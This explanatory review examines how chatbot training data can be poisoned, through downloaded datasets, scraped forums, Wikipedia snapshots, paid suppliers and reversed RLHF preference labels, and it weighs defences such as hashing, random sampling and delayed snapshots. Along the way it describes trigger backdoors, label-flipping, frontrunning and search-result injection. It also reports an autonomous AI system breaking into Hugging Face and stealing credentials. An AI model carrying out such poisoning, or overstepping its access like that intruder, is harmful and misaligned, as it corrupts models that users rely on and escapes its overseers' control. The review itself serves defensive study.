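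### From poisoned labels to poisoned conversations

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) wrote the best-known early study of poisoned fine-tuning data for language models, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They studied instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with the right answers, and were worried about collections that accept outside contributions or combine many existing datasets.

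The team first trained versions of the T5 model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half were for classifying a text's sentiment and half for detecting toxicity. The team spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, over five of the datasets. Each was a negative text that mentioned James Bond but was labeled positive. The 3-billion-parameter model then misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him, across thirteen tasks that were not in its training data. Its accuracy on ordinary text didn't drop.

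Several of those thirteen tasks involved recognising insults or hate speech. The poisoned model tended to classify such comments as harmless whenever the name appeared, so a developer who used it as a toxicity filter would have let them through. Data from a public repository can therefore damage both the chatbot and the tools a developer uses to check data.

An adversary who publishes a dataset can label its examples falsely, which makes the attack more effective. Wan and colleagues tested an attack that used only correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would accept. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. Checking every label would therefore have weakened the attack but not stopped it.

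The goal of the second experiment, which used 756 training tasks, was to make the model fail at any task when a chosen phrase appeared. When 756 poisoned examples were concentrated in two tasks, the phrase lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop in a clean model. When the same number were spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. This is mildly reassuring about a single bad dataset on a narrow subject, but the first experiment showed that harm can also spread from a handful of datasets to related tasks.

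Wan and colleagues warn that larger models are easier to poison, but their results are mixed. In the first experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the smallest one. In the second, the largest model lost fewer points than the smallest, 25.0 compared with 36.9.

They also tried to clean the data by discarding the examples that a partly trained model found hardest to predict. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest cut the error rate to 35.2% but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3%. These results depended on measuring difficulty after only two rounds of training. After six rounds, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has no obvious way to choose when to measure.

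T5 is old now, and judging sentiment is very different from holding a conversation. Chen, Ivanov and colleagues tested chatbots in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models* (2024). They fine-tuned four models, including an early LLaMA, on everyday conversations, about 2% of which contained a trigger and a harmful reply that the adversary had fixed in advance. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time.

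Weeks and colleagues' triggers worked less often on DD-BART, even with 10% of conversations poisoned. This is probably partly because their adversary wrote only the user's side, while Chen and colleagues' adversary wrote both sides, as a publisher can. But the models also differed, and one fixed reply is easier to learn than a variety of insults.

More recent work studies attacks that need no trigger phrase. *PoisonForge* (2026) explicitly considers developers who download unverified datasets from Hugging Face. The adversary supplies about 1% of the examples, typically ten pairs that contain about 3,000 of the 171,000 tokens in the training data. The model learns to insert content the adversary chose, such as the name of a particular company or person, whenever a user asks for one kind of task. It behaves normally otherwise, and the developer has no odd phrase to search for. *Localize-and-Detect*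 (2026) assumes the same adversary and proposes auditing the finished model instead of the data.

Neither paper tests toxic replies. The equivalent in a chatbot would be callousness towards users who raise a particular subject, such as self-harm. A developer would be unlikely to notice it without testing that subject.

### What repositories scan for

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware each time someone changes a repository, according to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*. It also scans for leaked passwords and access keys, and for malicious code in pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when someone opens it. Two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, provide further scans. Protect AI's tool catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other files, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. JFrog looks for malicious behaviour in models,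 and its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists file types for models and numerical data, none of which is a usual format for conversations.

VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on Hugging Face for datasets as well as models. VirusTotal describes data poisoning as a growing risk, but the tools in its announcement examine code and file formats.

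A conversation dataset is usually plain text with no code to run, so even a highly toxic one can pass all these scans. The "ok" badge beside a file means the scanner found no malware. None of these companies describes automatically checking the content of conversations. Hugging Face moderates content separately from scanning, so it may still remove a harmful dataset after it is uploaded. It couldn't sensibly ban all toxic text, because researchers need collections such as DiaSafety to build and test classifiers.

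The scans do address a real danger. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's own processing systems and then stole credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder was an autonomous AI system, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its models' involvement. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the company's later report, points out that such findings cover only the systems and logs the company examined. A developer who had recorded a dataset's hash before July could check that dataset for tampering by downloading it again and comparing the hashes.

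### Whether anyone has planted a toxic dataset

None of these sources documents a confirmed case of someone publishing a toxic conversation dataset to harm its users. The July dataset was hostile, but the harmful part was its code. Researchers have also openly published poisoned datasets. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which found that poisoning can survive defences that filter or rewrite the data, released four, each labelled as poisoned. The label warns people who find the original, but someone could upload a copy without it.

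The closest claim to a covert case comes from a personal blog and involves computer code. According to theguptalog's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), in October 2025 the blogger uploaded 1,000 rows of clean code and 50 rows with a hidden flaw, under a description copied from a popular dataset. The blogger reports 2,400 downloads in six months, and says that Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours of the blogger reporting it but had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it.

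The claim is hard to check because the dataset is gone and the picture of its page is a mock-up. The blogger also doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data. But if the account is right about notification, developers can't rely on being told when a dataset is removed for safety reasons.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A developer whose chatbot turns abusive would struggle to tell an insult planted by an adversary from one someone posted in earnest, and might blame the base model for either.

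### What the developer can still trust

A developer who uses a stranger's dataset has to treat its description, labels, roles and any included test set as unverified. An adversary who wrote the training conversations could also supply a test set that omits the contexts where the chatbot turns toxic, so good results on it don't show that the finished chatbot is safe. Download counts show that a dataset is popular, but most of the people who downloaded it may never have read it.

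A dataset from a known research group is a safer choice, especially if the group has explained how it collected the conversations and other people have examined them. A hash is most useful for this kind of dataset, because if the developer's copy matches a hash published on the group's own website, the developer can rely on the group's reputation and on other people's findings about the same file.

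Once a developer has a fixed copy of a dataset, its contents don't change, whoever published it. The developer can record the copy's hash, read it and run classifiers over it, and the results will still apply months later. The developer may have missed some toxic pairs, but no new ones can enter that copy.

The developer also knows exactly how many pairs came from the publisher. If a downloaded dataset supplies 3,000 of the 100,000 pairs in a training set, its publisher can be responsible for at most 3,000 toxic pairs, or 3% of the set. That limit may be tolerable for general toxicity, but it doesn't prevent a trigger, because 3,000 is many times the number that Souly and colleagues needed for one. Using only 30 pairs from an unknown publisher would be far safer, but so few are hardly worth downloading, and the developer could read them all.

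## Conversations scraped from forums

A developer who wants conversations about a particular subject, such as running or home repair, can often scrape them from a public forum. An adversary can join the forum as an ordinary user and post toxic replies, hoping that someone will later scrape them as training data.

The adversary controls only their own posts. With several accounts they can write more than one side of a thread, but other users can still join in, object or report them. The posts reach the training data only if the forum's moderators leave them up and the developer chooses to scrape that part of the forum. How each post is used in training depends on how the developer splits threads into context-response pairs.

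The way a developer selects conversations can be enough to defeat an adversary. If a developer draws 60,000 pairs at random from the 727 million that Henderson and colleagues made from Reddit, an adversary who wants to supply 1% of them needs about 7.3 million toxic pairs in the full collection. If the developer instead takes all 60,000 from one small forum, the adversary needs only 600. Small forums are therefore easier targets, and they may also best fit the developer's subject.

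Different studies cover the two parts of this route. Weeks and colleagues and Cheruvu and colleagues added toxic pairs directly to the training data and measured the effect, while Carlini and colleagues studied whether planted text would reach a dataset. Testing the whole route on a live forum would mean abusing real people.

### What becomes of one hostile reply

In an invented thread on a running forum, Cara writes that her first race is on Sunday and that she is afraid of coming last. An adversary named Moth tells her to stay home and spare everyone the wait. Dev quotes Moth's sentence and asks Moth what is wrong with him. Eli tells Moth that this was harsh, but that Cara probably should stay home. Fay then replies directly to Cara that someone always comes last and nobody minds.

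The table shows how many pairs contain Moth's words under five ways of collecting the thread.

| How the developer collects the thread | Pairs made | Moth's words in the response | Moth's words only in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply, with the chain of posts it answers as context | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Posts in order of time, with up to three earlier posts as context | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the reply to Cara with the most votes, which is Fay's | 1 | 0 | 0 |
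| Every reply, after a moderator has deleted Moth's post, leaving out any pair with a gap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but closing the gap | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dev meant to defend Cara, but because he quoted Moth's insult, his post gives the chatbot a second example of a response that contains it. A developer can avoid this by removing quoted text before making the pairs.

Eli's reply is also toxic, but a count of the adversary's own posts would miss it because the adversary didn't write it. After the moderator deletes Moth's insult, the developer closes the gap in the thread, and Eli's remark becomes a direct reply to Cara that insults her.

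The developer can choose which row of the table applies, but Moth can't. The two methods that keep out all of Moth's words also discard three of the four pairs.

### What a snapshot preserves

Moderators can delete a post from the live site, but not from copies that other people have already made. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem on Wikipedia, which many language datasets draw on. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition.

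Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. But if someone vandalises an article just before it is copied into the snapshot, the vandalism stays in the snapshot and in every dataset built from it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning, because the adversary's edit is captured before editors can revert it. In split-view poisoning, by contrast, the content changes after the dataset's compilers have looked at it.

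Frontrunning requires a snapshot with a predictable timetable, which Wikipedia's had, and vandalism that lasts until the snapshot captures it. The team examined 18 months of edits and found that editors made about half of their reversions within five minutes and roughly a third after more than an hour. From these delays and the timetable, the team estimated that an adversary could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot if there had been no other obstacles.

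That estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing, but it doesn't account for the bans and editing limits that would probably stop anyone from vandalising so many articles. For ethical reasons, the team made no edits, so it did not demonstrate an actual attack. Estimates for the other languages it examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias tended to be more exposed because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict.

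One defence is to copy the articles in random order. An adversary who can't tell when an article's turn will come has to keep the vandalism in place for the whole snapshot. If editors need $\Delta$ hours on average to remove vandalism and the snapshot takes $T$ hours, the protected share of articles is about

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

With an average of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, this comes to about 90%. The remaining 10% can't be compared directly with the original 6.5%, which was a lower bound. The calculation also assumes that the adversary doesn't use new accounts to put the vandalism back.

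A more thorough defence is for the publisher to hold back the snapshot, apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime, and then release it. According to Carlini and colleagues, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as much would remain. The publisher should accept late changes only from trusted editors, because an adversary could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good material.

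Both defences depend on someone noticing the vandalism. They work less well for articles that few people read and for languages with few editors, and they do nothing about changes that look legitimate to a human reader.

A developer who scrapes a forum takes a private snapshot of it. The timing is rarely public, so it is difficult for an adversary to post toxic messages just before the scrape, a tactic called frontrunning. The adversary may not need to, because an insult can stay up for years on a forum with little moderation.

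The developer can still use a similar delay, for example by collecting only posts that are at least a month old and checking just before training that they are still online. The month should run from the date of each post rather than the start of the thread, because anyone can add a comment to a ten-year-old thread that moderators no longer read.

### The campaign to poison AI

In 2026, posting false material for AI systems to absorb became a form of protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the goal as making future systems less useful.

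The best-known group is a Reddit community that started in January. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that it had 46,000 followers. The article calls it r/poison, but the Reddit spokesperson it quotes and other outlets call it r/poisonai. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported 45,000 followers in June, which makes 46,000 plausible. However, Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), a Brazilian report published four days before AdNews' article, gave only 34,000. The reports don't explain the difference. Many followers may never have posted anything.

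The community's moderator told Exame that the only reason for creating it was hatred of generative AI. Most of the posts are absurd news. According to *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem*, an article in the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna, some version of Donald Trump's death appears there almost every day, alongside items such as a collaboration between the K-pop group BTS and Kanye West.

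A chatbot fine-tuned on these posts would probably learn more nonsense than cruelty. A developer can also easily leave out a community whose purpose is clear from its name, but it would be much harder to find followers who post the same kind of material elsewhere on Reddit.

Another project, Poison Fountain, bypasses forums. It asks website owners to hide links where AI companies' crawlers will find them. The links lead to computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026) notes in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that AI companies may be able to filter out the code.

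Some people plant posts for money. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were covertly posting there to influence chatbots' answers. The moderators then banned new posts on both subjects. These sellers have more reason than the protesters to sound sincere. If a developer later scrapes their posts, the text enters the training data even though the sellers were trying to influence search answers.

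None of these reports identifies a model that any of the groups has changed. This is only weak evidence that the groups have failed, because outsiders can't look for an effect until a company has trained a model on the posts and released it. The number of posts isn't an obstacle, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a trigger in pretraining, and a community of this size could write that many in a day. But the researchers placed their documents directly in the training data, and every document taught the same response to the same trigger. The community's posts tell many different stories, and the companies' filters may remove them.

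### Why a false answer doesn't show a changed model

The community's best-known success is easy to mistake for evidence of a changed model. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, a feature that writes short answers to search queries, told users that Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, blames poisoned training data. The argument behind that explanation has four steps:

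1. Members of r/poisonai posted that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. This is true.
2. AI companies train their models on Reddit conversations. This is also true in general, although nobody has shown that these particular posts were in any company's training data.
3. DuckDuckGo's assistant, which uses those companies' models, repeated the story. This is true as well.
4. The posts therefore changed a model through training. This doesn't follow, because the assistant also searches the web while composing an answer, and the posts could have reached it that way.

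The details of the case strongly suggest that the false answer came from search. According to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the answer cited a false news article about the deaths and an unrelated ABC News report. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists Claude 4.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 3 among the models that DuckDuckGo uses. Both came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed, so neither could have learned the story in its original training. Dellinger doesn't say which model wrote the answer, but any of them could have summarised a false page without having been trained on the story.

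Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted by Exame, also thinks the model may have been working correctly on information that someone had manipulated. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said its assistant had been "deliberately tricked". The fix fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a company can also block one answer from a model that has learned a falsehood.

Ferdinand also warns that ten pages with the same story may all come from one post. For broad web crawls, which no trusted editor reviews, Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept an item only if it appears on many different websites. A campaign that gets its stories copied from site to site would weaken this check on training data.

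To show that the posts had changed a model, researchers would have to turn off web search and test two models that differed only in whether their training data included the posts. Comparing an older commercial model with a newer one would be much less convincing, because the two would differ in many other ways and the newer one's training data might include press coverage of the hoax.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how well planted text works through search. The Cornell Tech team put 176 questions to three open-source deep-research agents, which run many web searches for each question and write a report with citations. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, most often Reddit.

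Without posting anything, the researchers used software to add about 13 words to a search result on its way to the agent. The added words usually recommended something that doesn't exist, such as an Austin restaurant called Sol Azteca. When the altered result reached the agent, the invented name appeared in 38% to 51% of reports. The altered result reached one agent, Co-STORM, in 60.6% of runs, and the name appeared in about half of the reports from those runs, or 30.7% of all its reports.

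When the altered result didn't reach an agent, the name never appeared. The researchers did no training, and every run used the same underlying language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the whole effect came from text that the agent retrieved for that question.

Planted text still worked in longer sources. When the researchers added it to the end of complete Reddit threads, it made up at most 4% of the text, but the name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which an agent retrieved the thread. They couldn't test commercial agents from OpenAI and Google the same way without putting false material on the live web. Google's agent may be more exposed, since user-written pages made up 12.1% of its citations, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI's.

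These results don't carry over to training. An agent answering a question reads the planted sentence among a limited number of search results. In a fine-tuning dataset, the same comment would become a few pairs among tens of thousands, fewer than Souly and colleagues needed even to implant a trigger.

### Scraped and licensed copies

Reddit blocks simple scraping tools, so Zhang and colleagues took full threads from an independent archive. A developer can do the same or pay Reddit for a licence. According to Exame, Google has paid 60 million dollars a year since 2024 for a licence to train on Reddit's conversations.

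A licence gives the developer good reason to believe that the posts come from Reddit and that no third party has altered them, but it doesn't show who wrote a post or why. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the content is clearly satire, so the community's posts may well be in the data that Reddit licenses.

Google's AI search answers once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit 60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* presented this as proof that Reddit posts were poisoning Google's AI. This argument has the same gap as the DuckDuckGo one, because a search answer can repeat a joke that the model didn't learn in training. The example also doesn't show that the joke came from the data Google licensed from Reddit.

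A platform holds records that a scraper can collect only in part, such as deletions, moderators' decisions, votes and account ages. The contract determines whether a customer receives them, and Exame's report on Google's licence doesn't specify what the licence includes.

Deletions are probably the most useful of these records. A scrape shows only what was online that day, and an archive may keep posts that moderators removed later. A licensed feed could report each removal, and the developer could remove the same post from its data before the next round of training, much as Wikipedia could apply late reversions to a snapshot. The reason for each deletion also matters, because people delete harmless posts to protect their privacy.

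A moderation history could supply that reason. It is weak evidence about posts that moderators left alone, since they may never have looked at them. Moderators also apply the platform's rules, which differ from what a developer needs. Reddit can reasonably allow a joke that readers recognise as satire, but the developer has to consider what happens when a chatbot repeats it outside that community. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. AdNews doesn't report how many fakes Reddit missed or how long it took to catch the others.

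A scraper can often see a post's vote total, but only the platform can check whether the same group of accounts keeps voting together. Votes also reflect what a community likes, and some communities like cruelty, so a low score is a better reason to drop a post than a high score is to keep one. Developers have to filter out low-scoring posts themselves, because a scraper collects them along with the rest. Krytyka Polityczna reports a similar problem in search, where comments at the end of old threads can reach AI systems even after users have voted them down.

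Filtering by account age helps against someone who registers a batch of accounts for one campaign. It does little against a patient adversary, since anyone who opened an account to join r/poisonai in January had a nine-month-old account by October. A strict minimum account age would also remove honest newcomers. On a running or pottery forum, newcomers write many of the nervous questions that a developer most needs paired with kind answers.

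## Data bought from outside suppliers

A developer who can't find suitable conversations can pay another company for them. The supplier may hire workers to write conversations, sell transcripts it already holds, or pay people to judge which of two replies is better. The developer knows who sold the data and has a contract with them, unlike with a dataset downloaded from a stranger's account. But bought data is usually private, so outside researchers can't examine it and report problems as they can with a public dataset.

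Cheruvu and colleagues consider only a malicious supplier, but toxic pairs can also come from a careless supplier, from a malicious worker at an honest supplier, or from someone who has broken into an honest supplier's systems.

### Who controls the delivery

| Case | Conversations | Labels | Quality report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious supplier | The supplier writes or selects all of them | The supplier sets all of them | The supplier can invent it |
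| Careless supplier | Workers write them with little supervision | Workers set them, sometimes by guessing | The supplier may believe it, but has checked too little |
| Malicious worker, honest supplier | The worker controls only their own | The worker controls only their own | The supplier writes it honestly, but may have missed the worker's changes |
| Intruder, honest supplier | The intruder can alter any that the stolen access reaches | The same | The supplier writes it honestly, but it may describe the data before the intruder changed it |

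A careless supplier contaminates data by accident rather than poisoning it deliberately, so a toxicity filter's error rates on ordinary abuse are a fair guide to how well it will work on that data. Data from a malicious supplier is no more trustworthy than a stranger's dataset, and the supplier may even have invented the workers' names.

A malicious worker can corrupt only the data they produce. If 200 workers each produce the same amount, that is 0.5% of the total. An intruder can change any amount of the data, but only after the honest work is done. If the supplier records a hash of the file at its last quality check and sends it to the developer separately, the developer can detect any later change.

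### What a contract is worth

A contract gives the developer recourse, such as a refund or damages, if the data turns out to be bad, but a refund doesn't change a chatbot that has already learned from the data. The supplier's promise also isn't evidence that the data is clean, because a malicious supplier can sign it too, and an honest supplier may not know that one of its workers is malicious. To enforce the promise, the developer has to find the toxic pairs and show that they were in the delivery, so it helps to keep an untouched copy with its hash and date.

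A contract can help the developer get evidence by requiring the supplier to attach the worker's code number to each conversation or to hand over its records of rejected work. The developer still has to trust the supplier to keep these records accurately.

A sample chosen by the supplier is weak evidence that the rest of the data is clean. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are toxic. A malicious supplier can offer a sample of 300 or 3,000 clean conversations, and the developer will see no toxic ones in either case. An honest supplier's sample can also mislead if it comes from a trial batch that the best workers wrote. Hiring an independent auditor doesn't help if the supplier picks what the auditor reads.

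### How many conversations to check

The developer gets much better evidence by drawing conversations at random from the delivered file. Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling: the buyer inspects a few items and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. If a share $p$ of the conversations is toxic, one random check misses the toxicity with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent checks all miss it with probability

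$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the purchased conversations are toxic, a developer who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance of finding no toxic ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs to check 299 ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, rounded up).

This assumes that reviewers recognise every toxic conversation they read. If they recognise only a share $r$, the probability of missing every toxic conversation becomes $(1-rp)^n$. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

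| Toxic share | Reviewers recognise all | Reviewers recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,985 |

Checking a few hundred examples is affordable and would reveal most contamination heavy enough to make a chatbot generally abusive. It is a poor defence against a trigger, which can take very few examples to plant. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 50 examples were sometimes enough, which is 0.05% of a dataset of 100,000.

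If 1% of the conversations in a delivery are toxic, a check of 299 will find none at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that a delivery that passes the check is 95% likely to be clean. Finding one toxic conversation also doesn't show that the share is as high as 1%, because 26% of such samples would contain at least one even if the share were only 0.1%. A developer who rejects every delivery after a single finding will therefore return some that are fairly clean.

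The calculation also depends on how the developer carries out the checks:

- The sample has to come from the final file. If the supplier replaces only the conversations that the reviewers flagged, the rest of the file is as toxic as before. A new delivery needs a new sample.
- Each draw has to be random across the whole file. Reading 299 neighbouring conversations may mean reading the work of one or two people.
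- The recognition rate has to hold for the kind of toxicity that is present. Reviewers who catch every insult but no callous replies to people in distress might average 60%, yet no number of checks would reveal a delivery whose only fault is callousness.

The formula also treats the file as very large. When the sample is a sizeable part of the file, the formula gives slightly more checks than necessary, so the error is on the safe side.

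If the developer knows which worker produced each conversation, it can make its checks more effective by spreading them evenly across workers. Suppose 100 workers each wrote 1% of the data, one of them made every conversation toxic, and reviewers recognise 60% of the toxic conversations they check. Reviewers would miss that worker 4.9% of the time with 500 random checks, but only 1.0% of the time ($0.4^5$) with five checks per worker. If the worker made just one conversation in ten toxic, reviewers would miss the worker about three times in four with either method.

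### Reversed labels

Suppliers also sell human judgements of replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a worker sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. The developer uses these preferences to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ in context $c$ is

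$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(R(c,a) - R(c,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. If a kind reply scores 2 and an insult scores 0, the formula gives the kind reply an 88% chance of being preferred. Training on a correct label widens that gap. If someone has reversed the label, training on the same two replies narrows the gap and can eventually make the insult score higher.

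A toxicity classifier can't find the reversal by looking for toxic text. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that developers expect harmful text in this kind of data, because the chatbot is supposed to learn to avoid it.

Sampling also works less well, because honest people often disagree about which reply is better. Suppose a second reviewer disagrees with a quarter of the honest labels. If someone reverses 5% of the labels, the reviewer will disagree with 27.5% of them. In 299 checks, that is about 82 disagreements instead of 75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer would learn more by checking pairs in which one reply is plainly abusive, since honest reviewers seldom disagree about those.

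Several teams have measured the effects of corrupted preference data. Rando and Tramèr simulated a worker who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful reply as better. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added preference pairs that favoured praise or criticism of a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considered an outside platform that runs the training and secretly reverses labels on pairs containing hate speech. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the labels that contributed most to a reward model's safety.

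| Study | Share corrupted | Result | Was toxicity tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% of pairs | With the trigger, the reward model's accuracy fell from 73% to 43% | Harmful replies, only with a trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% of pairs | The finished chatbot gave harmful replies after the trigger | Harmful replies, only with a trigger |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data | On average, the reward model preferred the planted reply to the original best one 80–95% of the time | No |
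| Entezami and Naseh | A quarter of the hate-speech pairs, about 6% of all pairs | The scores of the finished models' replies shifted | Hate speech, but without a count of toxic replies |
| Shi and colleagues | 5% of pairs, chosen for their effect | The 1-billion-parameter reward model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8 | Safety judgements, but no chatbot |

Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that a single malicious worker in a large workforce is unlikely to change the finished chatbot. In their experiments, on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, poisoning 0.5% of about 42,500 pairs (212 pairs) was enough to damage the reward model, but changing the chatbot took 5% (about 2,100). If 200 workers contributed equally, those amounts would be the work of one person and ten people. Once the attack on the chatbot succeeded, the trigger also worked on subjects that the poisoned pairs didn't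 cover.

However, the 5% figure isn't a safe limit. A 3% share was enough when the worker targeted a single topic. It was also enough, though with a weaker effect, when the team trained the chatbot for two rounds instead of one. The team also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the same requests were used to train both the reward model and the chatbot.

In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each request and judged the replies. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, which would make it harder for a worker to attach a trigger to a false label. A supplier could also ask three people to judge each pair of replies, so that one malicious worker couldn't outvote two honest ones who agreed. Neither measure protects against a malicious supplier, which can set every label itself.

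Careless and malicious labelling errors need different checks, because a test of general quality can catch the careless ones but miss the malicious ones. When Shi and colleagues reversed 5% of about 102,000 labels at random, the smaller reward model's score for general chat fell from 89.4 to 84.1, while its safety score hardly changed. When they chose which 5% to reverse, the safety score fell sharply, but the chat score rose slightly from the original 89.4 to 91.3.

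Choosing those labels required access to the whole dataset and a model trained on it. A malicious supplier would have both, and an intruder might, but an ordinary worker wouldn't. About 510 chosen labels, or half a per cent, were enough to lower the safety score to 83.1.

Rando and Tramèr found much less benefit from choosing which pairs to corrupt, probably because their attack used a trigger, which clean examples do little to counteract. Without a trigger, correct labels on similar pairs work against a reversed label, so it matters which labels the adversary reverses.

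The steep early drop in safety is consistent with PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for corrupted preference data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises PoisonBench's main result as a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect. If that means each doubling of the share adds about the same harm, the first fraction of a per cent matters most.

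Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack requires control over both the text and the labels, so a malicious supplier is better placed to carry it out than a worker who only judges replies. The researchers found the planted replies difficult to detect because they closely resembled the genuine ones. Using different data to train the reward model and the language model weakened the attack. A developer could go further and buy the two datasets from different suppliers, although nobody in these studies tested that.

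Entezami and Naseh study the kind of toxicity closest to what concerns a chatbot developer, but their evidence is the weakest. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they used a reward model instead of people to judge the replies. After they reversed a quarter of the hate-speech labels, one reward model's accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 63.7%, so a buyer looking at overall accuracy might not have noticed a problem.

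More recent work is largely theoretical. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum number of labels an adversary would need to reverse to produce a chosen reward model. It concludes that some known attacks could have the same effect with fewer reversals, so the shares in the table aren't necessarily minimums.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. For a simplified model, it proves that reversing the label on a pair of responses changes that pair's effect on every training step by the same fixed amount. An adversary with the whole dataset could therefore estimate the combined effect of many reversals in advance. For more general models, the change varies during training, which makes such planning harder.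 *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds on this result to design training methods that can withstand both deliberate reversals and ordinary mistakes.

### Known failures at suppliers

The best-documented case of bad data involves Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of training data. Futurism reported on internal documents that Inc. magazine had obtained about a Scale AI project for Google called "Bulba Experts". Scale AI was supposed to staff the project with experts in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, wrong information and text generated by GPT.

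From what has been reported, the supplier was careless. The workers probably wanted to be paid for less effort, and the report doesn't mention toxic conversations or an attempt to harm Google's models. Random sampling should catch a failure on this scale. Even if only 5% of a delivery is gibberish, a random check of 100 items will miss it less than 1% of the time. Pasted model output is harder to recognise because it reads well, and it can pass on traits of the model that wrote it even when the text shows no sign of them.

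Scale AI also left clients' material exposed. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, describes Business Insider's discovery that anyone with the link could open Google Docs containing private emails and confidential training materials, and could edit some of them. There is no report that outsiders edited any files, but the ability to do so makes the exposure more serious for a buyer than a leak alone. If a stranger had changed the labelling instructions, honest workers could have produced wrong labels by following them exactly.

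In 2026, intruders broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services, after someone inserted malicious code into it. According to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the stolen material appears to include workers' identity documents and recordings of their faces and voices. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, but Mercor hadn't confirmed the claim. The intruders may also have had access to clients' datasets.

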